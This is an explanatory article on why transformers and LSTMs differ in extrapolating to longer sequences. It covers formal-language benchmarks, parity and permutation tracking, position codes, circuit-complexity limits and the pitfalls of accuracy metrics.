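# How transformers and LSTMs extrapolate to sequences longer than their training data

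## How the two architectures read a sequence, and how extrapolation is measured

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers are neural network architectures for processing sequences, such as text, computer code or strings of digits. Both read a sequence as a row of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. Training uses examples to make many small changes to the network's numerical weights to reduce its error. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM. The transformer followed in 2017, and almost all large language models now use it or a variant of it.

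In use, a model may well receive a sequence longer than any in its training data. Length generalisation is correct behaviour on such sequences. The training range is the span of lengths in the training data, for example 1 to 40 tokens. An LSTM and a transformer can both fit a task perfectly inside the training range and then behave quite differently outside it. On some tasks the LSTM stays correct while the transformer's accuracy falls to chance, on others the transformer extrapolates further, and on many both fail. Much of the difference comes from how each network moves information along the sequence.

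### The LSTM: one step, used again at every token

An LSTM is a recurrent network. It takes one token, updates a memory of fixed size, and moves on to the next token. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write any recurrent network as a single function, $h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$. Here $x_t$ is the vector that stands for token number $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector in which the network keeps what it retains of the input so far. In the LSTM the function $R$ has this form:

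$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(b_f + U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(b_i + U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(b_o + U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t) && \text{output gate}\\
u_t &= \tanh(b_u + U_u h_{t-1} + W_u x_t) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= i_t \circ u_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \circ g(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
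\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, the circle means multiplication entry by entry, and $g$ is either tanh or the identity function. Each gate is therefore a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each old memory entry is kept, the input gate how much new content is added, and the output gate how much of the cell state passes into $h_t$. The network carries both $c_t$ and $h_t$ forward, and "hidden state" often refers loosely to the pair. The 1997 design had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it later, according to the review of the LSTM in *xLSTM* (2024).

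An LSTM with a single memory entry can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd. In one such LSTM, the output gate and the candidate content are fixed at 1, and $g$ is the identity function. The forget gate is close to 1 when the token is 0 and close to 0 when the token is 1, and the input gate opens only when the token is 1 and the memory is 0. (With a large constant $K$, $f_t = \sigma(K/2 - Kx_t)$ and $i_t = \sigma(K(x_t - h_{t-1} - 1/2))$ do this.) On the sequence 1 0 1 1, the memory starts at 0, and the first 1 opens the input gate and sets the memory to 1. The 0 leaves the memory unchanged. The next 1 erases the old value while the input gate stays closed, so the memory returns to 0. The last 1 sets it to 1 again, which correctly indicates an odd number of 1s.

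These weights don't depend on the sequence length, so the same step that gives the parity of four tokens also gives the parity of four thousand, provided the gates stay very close to 0 and 1. A forget gate at 0.99 instead of 1 would shrink a stored 1 to less than 0.01 over a run of 500 zeros. These weights were also set by hand, and experiments are needed to show whether training finds anything like them.

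### The transformer: a fixed stack of layers, each drawing on many tokens

A transformer holds one vector for every token and updates all of them together, layer by layer. The central operation is attention, in which the new vector for a token is a weighted average of material from other tokens. Language models use causal self-attention, where a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. For token $i$:

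$$
\begin{aligned}
q_i &= W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j\\
s_{ij} &= \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + b(i,j) \qquad (j \le i)\\
\alpha_{ij} &= \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j
\end{aligned}
$$

The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$, and their product is large when token $j$ has the kind of content that token $i$'s query matches. The softmax, which is the fraction in the last line, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The average combines the values $v_j$. The term $b(i,j)$ is one way to supply a position code, which tells the transformer where each token is. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) puts several common position codes into this form; other codes change the token vectors themselves. A layer runs several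 of these attention operations in parallel, then passes each token's vector through a small network. The next layer does the same with different learned weights. The main model in Zhou and colleagues' experiments has six layers.

Suppose one attention operation processes the same input, 1 0 1 1. The last token's query gives a score of 2 to any 0 and a score of 0 to any 1, each value is the bit itself, and there is no position term. The weights are then 0.71 on the 0 and about 0.10 on each 1, so the weighted average of the values is 0.29. Swapping the first two tokens to make 0 1 1 1 leaves the average at 0.29, because the sum runs over the same four items. If we add a position term that subtracts 1 from the score for every step of distance, the average is 0.59 for the original order and 0.80 for the swapped order, so the network can distinguish them.

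How much a transformer needs a position code depends on the kind of attention it uses. If every token can attend to every other, a transformer without a code cannot detect order. Causal attention provides some information about order, because after one layer the first token's vector reflects one token, the second token's vector reflects two, and so on, and the next layer can use these differences. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that causal transformers pick up position in this way, though their own best results on long additions needed a well-designed code.

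### Where a longer input strains each design

An LSTM applies the same update once per token, so a 500-token input takes 500 updates in sequence. A six-layer transformer makes six rounds of updates whether the input has 40 tokens or 500, and a longer input only adds work within each round. A rule that needs one step per token therefore fits the LSTM's structure directly, while a transformer must compress the rule into a few parallel rounds. The transformer may learn a shortcut that gives correct answers within the range of lengths it was trained on without carrying out the rule step by step.

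Transformers have the advantage in memory. An LSTM with 256 memory cells has the same 256 after 500 tokens as after 40, so if the task is to reproduce the input, it must fit more and more information into the same space. A transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens available. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that this difference affects learning. A transformer can, in principle, recompute the current state from the whole past at every token. A recurrent network cannot do this, which pushes it to update its hidden state with each token as it arrives, exactly as a step-by-step rule requires.

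The two architectures also differ in how they handle position. In a transformer trained on sequences of 40 tokens, token 41 may have a position value, or a distance from token 1, that never occurred in training, so the layers' response to it is untested. An LSTM has no new position value to process at token 41 because it applies the same function to the current token and state at every step. Its inputs remain similar to those it was trained on as long as the state stays within the region that training covered.

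A scratchpad, also called a chain of thought, changes the comparison of depth. It consists of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of adding 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. Without a scratchpad, the model must produce the answer, 0, straight after the input. With one, it first writes the running sums 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. A transformer goes through all its layers for each token it writes and can draw on what it has already written, so a scratchpad lets its chain of computation grow with the problem. In a third format, the model gives each running sum as it reads the matching input token. This suits a recurrent network better because the required output tracks the hidden state.

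### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or with any other number. The formula $2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ gives these four terms for every value of $c$, and its fifth term is $10 + 24c$. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) uses this sequence to illustrate that a learner needs assumptions beyond the data to choose among the rules that fit it.

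The rules "report the parity of the whole string" and "report the parity of the first 40 bits" agree on every string of up to 40 bits. Even training a network on all of these strings, about 2.2 trillion, would give no evidence for one rule over the other. On random longer strings, the second rule is wrong half the time.

Inductive bias is whatever makes an architecture prefer one rule among the many that fit the training data. Delétang and colleagues also count the training method and the distribution of starting weights as sources of this bias, so the preference depends on both the architecture and how it is trained. The preference can't be inferred from a score inside the training range, since every candidate rule scores perfectly there.

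Mathematical guarantees are possible only if the set of candidate rules is narrowed first. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) treat generalisation to new examples and generalisation to longer examples separately. Their guarantees cover transformers of fixed numerical precision and depend on the size of the models' parameters. In that setting, they find that increasing the training length can be exponentially more efficient than adding samples. The parity example suggests why, since a single 41-bit string may distinguish the two rules when another 40-bit string cannot.

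### A scale for tasks

Many experimenters use the theory of computation to predict how hard a task will be. A finite-state machine is an idealised device that has a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol. Its only memory is its current state. The standard example is the two-state parity machine, in which a 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Adding memory to such a machine produces the classes of the Chomsky hierarchy.

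| Class of task | Least memory that suffices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | The machine's own state | Parity of a string of bits |
| Context-free | A stack, with access only to the top item | Reversing a string |
| Context-sensitive | A tape about as long as the input, with access to every item | Writing a string out twice |

Delétang and colleagues classify a task by the type of machine needed to turn its inputs into its outputs. This class doesn't directly measure difficulty. For example, sorting a list of digits from 0 to 4 counts as context-sensitive, even though five counters are enough to do it. The ranking of classes also doesn't match how easy the tasks are for either network. An LSTM works much like a finite-state machine with some ability to count, while a transformer doesn't resemble any of the machines in the table.

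### How scores can mislead

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes length generalisation in the strict sense as accurate processing of strings of any length after training on a finite sample of bounded length. Experiments can only test up to some maximum length. Delétang and colleagues train on lengths 1 to 40, test on lengths 41 to 500, and acknowledge that success up to 500 does not strictly establish success beyond it. They also average accuracy over the test lengths, which can hide a breakdown. A network that is perfect up to length 270 and then guesses between two answers scores 75%, the same as a network that is right 75% of the time at every length.

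The choice of accuracy measure is a larger source of confusion. Token accuracy is the share of output tokens that are right, while exact-match accuracy is the share of test sequences whose whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, an answer of $L$ tokens is entirely right with probability $p^L$. At 0.99 per token, that is 67% for 40 tokens and 0.7% for 500. Exact-match accuracy therefore falls sharply with length even though the network is no worse at any single token. Raising per-token accuracy to 0.999 gives 61% at 500 tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this relation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. They concede that errors are not really independent, but the GPT-3 family's accuracy on arithmetic did fall roughly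 geometrically as answers grew longer.

The formula is best treated as a baseline, because real error rates can change during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in, one per turn. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per step, a model would have an even chance of a flawless run at about 69 steps. The best model in their main comparison was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below an even chance within 15. Accuracy per turn declined during the task, partly because the context grew longer and partly because the models' earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

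Exact match and token accuracy can both mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of 100-digit additions, over 90% of the errors in wrong answers were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs that failed almost completely. An answer with one wrong digit scores zero on exact match but about 99% on token accuracy. Token accuracy can also overstate success, since a list with 92% of its items in the right place is still not sorted, and random guessing scores 50% on a binary output. The two scores are identical for about half of Delétang and colleagues' tasks, including parity, because the answer is a single token.

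Results also depend on the seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten seeds, arguing that this shows whether an architecture can learn the right procedure at all. Someone who trains a single network will also want to know the average, which can be much lower. When the task is to decide whether the first and last symbols of a string match, their transformer scores 96.4% with its best seed and 67.7% on average. On sorting, the transformer scores 91.9% with its best seed and 35.7% on average, while the LSTM scores 99.3% and 79.4%. The search for the best score covered learning rates and seeds for both architectures, but also five options for the position code for the transformer, which gives the transformer an advantage when best runs are compared.

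Averaging accuracy over training runs can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers a little longer than those in training. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that extrapolated well and one that did not, so few networks scored near the mean. The clusters remained when the experimenters replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the $p^L$ effect alone does not explain the split. For such results, the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do are more informative than the mean. Zhou and colleagues' ten runs with their best position code all reached perfect accuracy within the training range but diverged widely beyond it, so identifying the good runs requires longer test sequences.

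A longer input usually also puts related tokens further apart, so a drop in the score could come from the added length or the added distance. In the task of matching the first and last symbols, each extra token increases the distance between them by one. In another of Delétang and colleagues' tasks, a string appears twice with one symbol hidden, and the network must find the matching symbol half the input away. Parity is different because a step-by-step solution only combines the current token with the current state. To separate the two effects, a test must hold the distance fixed while the input grows, for instance by keeping two related tokens 30 places apart and adding irrelevant tokens around the pair.

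## Fifteen algorithmic tasks, trained to length 40 and tested to length 500

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, and researchers still use their experimental design. For example, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses the same training and test lengths, with 512 test strings at each length. The original networks were small and each learned a single task, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The scores are useful for comparing transformers with LSTMs because both had the same tasks, training lengths and scoring.

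At each training step, the experimenters drew a length between 1 and 40 and generated 128 new strings of that length. A run lasted a million steps, or 128 million strings. The LSTM had one layer with a hidden state of 256 numbers. The transformer had five layers, and its attention was not causal, so every token could attend to every other. Both networks read the whole input, followed by a row of blank tokens, and produced their answers at the blanks. Neither received its own earlier output as input, which affected the results on copying.

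The transformer runs covered five options for encoding position: no encoding, fixed sine and cosine waves, a rotation of the query and key vectors (RoPE), a penalty on attention that grows with distance (ALiBi), and the relative encoding from Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. With three learning rates and ten seeds, each task had 150 transformer runs, compared with 30 for the LSTM. The scores below are the best run's token accuracy in per cent, averaged over the test lengths.

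| Task | Required output | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the count of one symbol is even | 50 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | The value of a sum such as 1 + 2 − 4, modulo 5 | 20 | 24.2 | 100 |
| Even pairs | Whether the first and last symbols match | 50 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Bucket sort | The input digits, 0 to 4, in order | 20 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| Duplicate string | The input written twice | 50 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
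| Binary addition | The sum of two binary numbers | 50 | 54.3 | 55.5 |

Delétang and colleagues count a score of 90% or more as success. By that standard, the LSTM solved five tasks, and the transformer solved two of those five, even pairs and sorting. Neither scored above 68% on the other ten. The LSTM's advantage therefore comes from three tasks: parity, simple modular arithmetic and cycle navigation, in which the network follows steps left and right around a ring of five positions. All three require keeping a running result modulo 2 or 5. The benchmark is good evidence that LSTMs extrapolate better on that kind of state tracking, but much weaker evidence that they extrapolate better in general.

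A more recent run of the same tasks supports the parity result but qualifies the one on cycle navigation. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) used the same training and test lengths and averaged over three seeds. Its LSTM scored 100% on parity, while transformers with two different position codes scored 49.9%. On cycle navigation, its LSTM averaged only 60.3%, whereas the LSTM in the original study averaged 90.0%, with a best run of 100%. A plain recurrent network, which has a hidden state but no gates, scored 100% on cycle navigation in the newer run.

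The LSTM's ability to count may be part of the problem. Delétang and colleagues suggest, in discussing LSTMs with added memory, that a network able to count does not always settle into a finite set of states. On cycle navigation, an LSTM could keep a total that grows with the input instead of returning to one of five states. This total would be correct on short inputs, but on long ones it could fall outside the range covered by training. Neither team tested this explanation on cycle navigation.

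### What happened inside the networks

Delétang and colleagues looked for finite states directly by training a plain recurrent network on parity and projecting its hidden states onto two dimensions. The states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the latest token. Parity needs only two states, but four work just as well. Each new token moves the network between these clusters, so a long string takes it through the same regions as a short one.

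Training rewards correct answers only on short strings, so it is not obvious why such clusters form. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the process in a plain recurrent network with 100 units, trained on every bit string up to length 10. Early in training, the network's states formed a tree that fitted the training strings one by one, much like a lookup table. Around when the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Eventually the network had a finite set of states, and every token led from one state in the set to another. From then on the network was correct on much longer strings, tested up to length 10,000.

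Their explanation starts with two strings, such as 1 and 111, that leave the network in nearby states. Both contain an odd number of 1s, so the correct answer is the same for both whatever tokens follow. If the network answers correctly for one and incorrectly for the other, moving the second state towards the first reduces the error. Training therefore tends to pull the two states together until they merge. There is no such pull between the states for 1 and 11, because those strings require different answers. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged had the same correct answer for every possible continuation.

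Merging also requires enough training strings and small starting weights, so a recurrent network does not always reach this solution. The mathematics applies to recurrent networks in general, but the parity experiment used a plain one, not an LSTM. A transformer does not carry a single state from token to token, so it has no direct counterpart to this process.

Delétang and colleagues compared the outputs of the transformer's first layer at several input lengths on the task of reversing a string. The activations for length 50 resembled those for length 40, the longest in training, but those for length 150 lay in a completely different region. Delétang and colleagues hypothesise that position codes cause this shift, because longer inputs bring new position values, and that the shift causes the transformer's failures on longer inputs.

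This hypothesis cannot explain all the results, because the transformer failed on parity even without a position code. Without a code, there are no new position values, and the transformer loses no information it needs, since parity does not depend on the order of the bits. Parity is also difficult in itself because changing any one bit changes the answer. Later experiments on addition test the role of position codes more directly.

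Cycle navigation revealed another cause of drift. The transformer's best score there was 61.9%, well above the chance level of 20%. Its attention weights showed that it had learned to compute the fraction of tokens of each type, using attention operations that spread their weight evenly over the whole sequence. The final position depends on the number of steps in each direction, but a fraction divides that number by the sequence length, so each step changes it less as the input grows. One extra step to the right changes the fraction by 0.05 in a 20-token input and by 0.002 in a 500-token input, so the later layers must separate values 25 times closer together. In the paper's plots of the last layer, five clear clusters at length 20 move towards the centre and mix as the input grows, which fits this explanation.

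More layers and more training did not fix these problems. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with a relative position code and 5 to 25 layers for between 100,000 and 10 million steps. No combination scored above 52.0% on parity. On sorting, the 25-layer transformer scored 93.0% after a million steps but 65.1% after ten million. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out success with some other training procedure.

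### Adding a stack or a tape

For the ten tasks on which both architectures failed, Delétang and colleagues gave a plain recurrent network an external memory, which in one version was a stack. At each step the network produced three weights that added up to 1, for pushing a new item, removing the top item and leaving the stack unchanged. The new stack was the weighted average of the three results. Averaging lets training adjust the actions gradually, which a hard choice between them would not allow.

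Adding a stack to the plain network raised its best score on string reversal from 62.0% to 100%. The network pushed each input symbol onto the stack until the first blank token arrived, then removed the symbols one at a time, which is the textbook method. On parity, which doesn't require a stack, it stored nothing on the stack. When trained to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols, the network failed on longer ones.

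A stack did not help with duplicating a string, because the symbol that must be output first lies at the bottom. For such tasks, another network had a tape on which it could write and move left or right. It scored 100% on both string duplication and binary addition in its best runs, though its average on addition was 74.3%. No network in the main comparison solved binary multiplication or square roots.

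These results support the idea that a recurrent network of fixed size needs more memory for such tasks, but the designers also helped the tape network by giving it an action that jumps exactly the input's length. The network could use this to return to the start of a string it had just written without learning to measure the distance. The designers also enlarged the stack and tape for the longer tests.

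The transformer keeps a vector for every input token, so its failure to duplicate strings can't come from a lack of memory in the same sense. In a further experiment, Delétang and colleagues fed each token of the answer back into the network before it produced the next one, as language models do. The transformer's best score on duplication rose from 52.8% to 100%, with an average of 92.7%, while the LSTM scored 51.7%. The researchers suggest that the transformer could now match each output token to a token a constant distance back. This result fits other evidence that transformers copy better than recurrent networks.

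The same change lowered the transformer's best score on sorting from 91.9% to 40.4%, probably because the new format required causal attention, in which tokens no longer have equal access to the whole sequence. Its score on binary addition rose to 69.0%, still far from solving the task. The low scores for duplication in the table apply to a transformer that must produce its whole answer at once, not to one that generates it token by token.

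### A re-test with accept-or-reject answers

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, changed the output to a single decision to accept or reject the string. They did this because the Chomsky hierarchy strictly concerns machines that recognise the members of a language (a set of strings), not machines that turn one string into another. Delétang and colleagues had avoided accept-or-reject tests because there is no general way to choose a sufficient set of strings that the network should reject.

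Butoi and colleagues addressed this difficulty by generating wrong strings in two ways. They generated half at random and made the other half by applying random edits, usually very few, to correct strings. They then checked that every string was wrong. Their benchmark, FLaRe, covers 18 languages, many of them counterparts of the earlier tasks. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) has since adopted the same method of generating wrong strings.

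All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. Each language had a fixed training set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them correct. The test set held 5,010 strings of 0 to 500 symbols, so about 8% of them were within the training range. Chance accuracy was roughly 50%.

The experimenters also tested inductive bias separately from expressivity, which here means whether an architecture can reach a solution at all. Both tests used training strings up to length 40, but their validation strings differed. Validation strings don't directly adjust the weights, but they determine when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. To test inductive bias, the experimenters used validation strings no longer than the training strings, so nothing favoured a rule that worked on longer ones, and they reported the average score over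 ten runs. To test expressivity, they used validation strings up to length 80 and reported the best score from 40 runs.

| Language | Strings to accept | Transformer, average | LSTM, average | Transformer, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | An odd number of 1s | 56 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Even pairs | First and last symbols match | 99 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority | More 1s than 0s | 97 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
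| Marked copy | A string, a marker, the same string again | 63 | 69 | 86 | 95 |

The averages come from the inductive-bias runs and the best scores from the expressivity runs, all in per cent. Suitable weights may exist even when an expressivity score is low, because the score measures only the weights that training found.

The parity result agrees with the earlier study. When trained only on accept-or-reject answers, the selected transformer reached 71% on its own training strings, so it had not learned the task even at short lengths. Butoi and colleagues also tried an extra training signal, which specified the symbols that could come next at each position, including the end of the string. With this signal, the transformer scored 95% on new short strings but 56% on the long test set, so it clearly failed to generalise to longer strings.

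The LSTM also relied on the extra signal, averaging 90% on parity with it and 66% without it. A parity string may end only when the count of 1s so far is odd, so the signal in effect gave the network the running parity after every token of a correct string. Results with the signal also varied widely between runs. Eight perfect runs and two at chance would give exactly the reported mean of 90% and standard deviation of 20 points. An LSTM trained this way could therefore fail completely with an unlucky seed, even on its best-known task.

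The ranking reversed on even pairs. In the earlier study, the LSTM solved the task with every seed, while the transformer averaged 67.7%. In the re-test, the transformer averaged 99% and the LSTM 83%. Both architectures still solved the task in their best runs, so the studies disagree only about how often training finds a solution.

Majority had no direct counterpart among the 15 tasks, but it suits a transformer that averages over its input. To decide whether 1s outnumber 0s, a network only has to compare the fraction of 1s with one half, so it does not need the exact counts that caused trouble on cycle navigation. Sorting does require counts, and the re-test's sorting results also differed from the earlier study's. The LSTM, which was almost perfect in the earlier study, scored 83% at best in the re-test, and the transformer scored 88% at best.

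### Why the two studies differ

The high scores on marked copy partly result from the output format. A correct string has one marker with equally long halves on either side. Most random strings break this pattern, as do most strings with an inserted or deleted symbol, so a network can reject them without comparing the halves symbol by symbol. It would fail mainly on strings where an edit replaced one symbol with another. About a quarter of the test strings are edited, and a third of edits are replacements, so a network that checks only the format could score well over 90%.

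Butoi and colleagues found direct evidence of such format checking on other languages. In their version of cycle navigation, the string consists of the moves followed by the final position, and all three architectures they tested reached only 93% accuracy. They erred mostly on strings with the right format but the wrong final digit, and larger networks and more training data did not get them past 93%. On binary addition, the recurrent networks made mistakes only on well-formed strings with incorrect sums. The earlier version of cycle navigation required networks to output the position, so checking the format would not have helped them.

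On marked copy, relying more on the strings' content may even have hurt extrapolation. One LSTM trained with the extra signal scored 99.5% on the training strings but only 57% on the long test set. The LSTM selected from the runs with longer validation strings and no extra signal scored lower on the training strings, at 97%, but higher on the long set, at 65%. The best run in that group reached 95%. An LSTM could reach such a score by checking only the lengths of the two halves, so the result does not show that it can compare two long strings, and it is compatible with the LSTM's failure to write a string out twice.

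Format checking explains less about even pairs, where any string of bits has a valid format. The amount of training data may matter more, since the earlier networks trained on 128 million freshly generated strings and the later ones reused the same 10,000. An LSTM must learn to remember the first symbol until the end, and a single accept-or-reject answer gives it little guidance on the intermediate steps. The later transformer also differed from the earlier one in using causal attention and a single position code.

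Depth and dropout are also possible causes. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them. Butoi and colleagues used dropout and five layers in all their networks, whereas the earlier recurrent networks had a single layer and no dropout. They suggest that these changes, along with a different activation function, may explain why their plain recurrent network did better than expected, but they did not test the changes one at a time. They did vary the number of parameters from about 32,000 to 128,000, and the transformer's best score on parity stayed at 54%.

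## Parity, modular sums and permutations

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, in which each token updates a small record and the answer depends on the record's final state. The LSTM led by a wide margin on parity in both surveys of algorithmic tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives more practical examples of state tracking, such as following the pieces in a chess game, evaluating computer code and keeping track of who holds which coin in a story.

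Researchers have proposed three explanations for why transformers do poorly on such tasks: their fixed number of layers, the shortcuts they learn in training, and their difficulty with functions whose output depends on every token. Parity and permutations help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Parity as an update and as an average

An LSTM can compute parity at any length by flipping one stored bit at every 1. A transformer layer instead averages over the tokens, which causes the same problem as on cycle navigation. If the attention weights are equal and $k$ of the $n$ bits are 1s, the average is $k/n$, so changing a 0 to a 1 raises it by only 0.025 at length 40 and 0.002 at length 500. The network must also take the length into account, because twenty 1s in 40 bits and twenty-one 1s in 42 bits both average 0.5 but have opposite parities.

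In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity at every length. A special token at position 0 collects the answer. The first layer averages the bits to obtain $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the input length, including the special token. The position code includes each token's position as a fraction, $i/n$, so a small network at each token can compare the two fractions and mark the token at position $k$. The code also includes +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones, which the second layer uses to test whether the marked position is even or odd. The string 1 0 1 1 contains three 1s, so the network marks position 3 and finds that the count is odd.

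This transformer made no mistakes in tests on lengths from 1 to 1,000, but its confidence shrinks as the input grows. For even $n$, the size of its final score is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $c = 1$, the right answer has a probability of 0.5002 at $n = 40$ and 0.5000015 at $n = 500$. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, can restore the confidence, but only without the small constant that software normally adds to prevent division by zero. The transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained in the ordinary way did not learn parity.

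Their construction also uses a position code that depends on the total length, which most tokens in a causal transformer cannot access. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this requirement. Their four-layer transformer computes parity using softmax attention and a position code that does not depend on length, without layer normalisation, and it works with causal attention. They also proved that a single layer cannot compute parity, so two layers are the minimum. Since suitable weights exist, transformers must fail on parity because training does not find them.

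### Fixed depth and permutations of five objects

On some other tasks, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot succeed at every length, whatever its weights. The argument comes from circuit complexity. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth is fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming the number of bits in their arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

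Parity belongs to TC⁰. One circuit that computes it, which Chiang and Cholak trace to a 1986 neural network, has a gate for each possible number of 1s. Gate 1 is on if the string has at least one 1, gate 2 if it has at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered gates and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For three 1s this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. A longer string requires more gates but no more depth.

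Permutations are harder because their order matters. Suppose five balls lie in five numbered places. Swapping places 1 and 3 and then places 3 and 5 moves the ball in place 5 to place 3. Doing the swaps in the other order moves it to place 1, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. A recurrent network can track the balls with a fixed memory because there are only 120 possible arrangements. For a circuit, however, following arbitrary sequences of permutations is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five objects through arbitrarily many permutations.

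Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to chess. When each move is written only as its starting and target squares, a suitable series of moves can produce any permutation of five pieces, so tracking the board is at least as hard as tracking the permutations. In their experiments, one recurrent layer was enough to learn permutations of five objects, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn them. The transformers also did worse than recurrent networks on easier state-tracking tasks, a gap that does not follow from the circuit argument.

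The argument also does little to limit what transformers can do at any particular length, because one with enough layers can handle it. A network can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 permutations. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can process any finite-state machine in this way, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. They also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 tokens from 19 such machines. For every machine, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length.

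A transformer can fall well below that level if it has fewer layers or is trained for less time. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of 1 to 16 permutations was at chance beyond 8, even after eight times the standard number of training steps. A recurrent version of the same depth, which feeds internal information from each step into the next, solved every length in the training range. Another copy, trained to reproduce that network's states, reached 96% accuracy at length 32 and 65% at length 64.

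A looped transformer can apply its layers more times to a longer input, so it tests whether more depth is enough. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) compares an LSTM with a looped transformer that applies one block up to once per symbol. This gives the transformer enough depth for a step-by-step solution, but it was still not exact on permutations of five objects. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) also finds that looping extends the range of lengths a transformer can handle on state tracking, while enlarging a transformer of fixed depth brings no comparable gain. However, the looped transformer's accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

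The LSTM's accuracy on permutations also fell in *The Lagrangian Brain*, from 99.9% at length 40, the longest training length, to 85.8% at length 1,000. If the chance of error at each step had been constant, it would have fallen only to about 97.5%, so errors became more frequent later in the sequence. The LSTM stayed exact on permutations of fewer objects and on other small groups.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar counts

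Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way of reproducing a step-by-step machine with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a shortcut can be completely correct. For example, permutations can be combined in pairs. They also proved that machines that can be built from modular counters and simple memory units have shortcuts whose depth stays constant as the number of steps grows. Permutations of five objects are not in this group.

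The shortcut for parity is to count the 1s with attention, then use the feedforward network that follows to compute whether the count is even. Without some periodic function, this network has to store an answer for every possible count, so it must be wider for longer inputs. A single layer can therefore compute parity for any fixed input length, but no single-layer transformer works for all lengths.

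The circuit with one gate per count shows how such a solution fails on longer strings. A version for 40 bits has 40 gates, and any string with more than 40 1s turns them all on. The additions and subtractions then cancel, so the circuit always outputs "even". Training data of up to 40 bits likewise contains no count above 40, while a random 500-bit string has about 250 1s.

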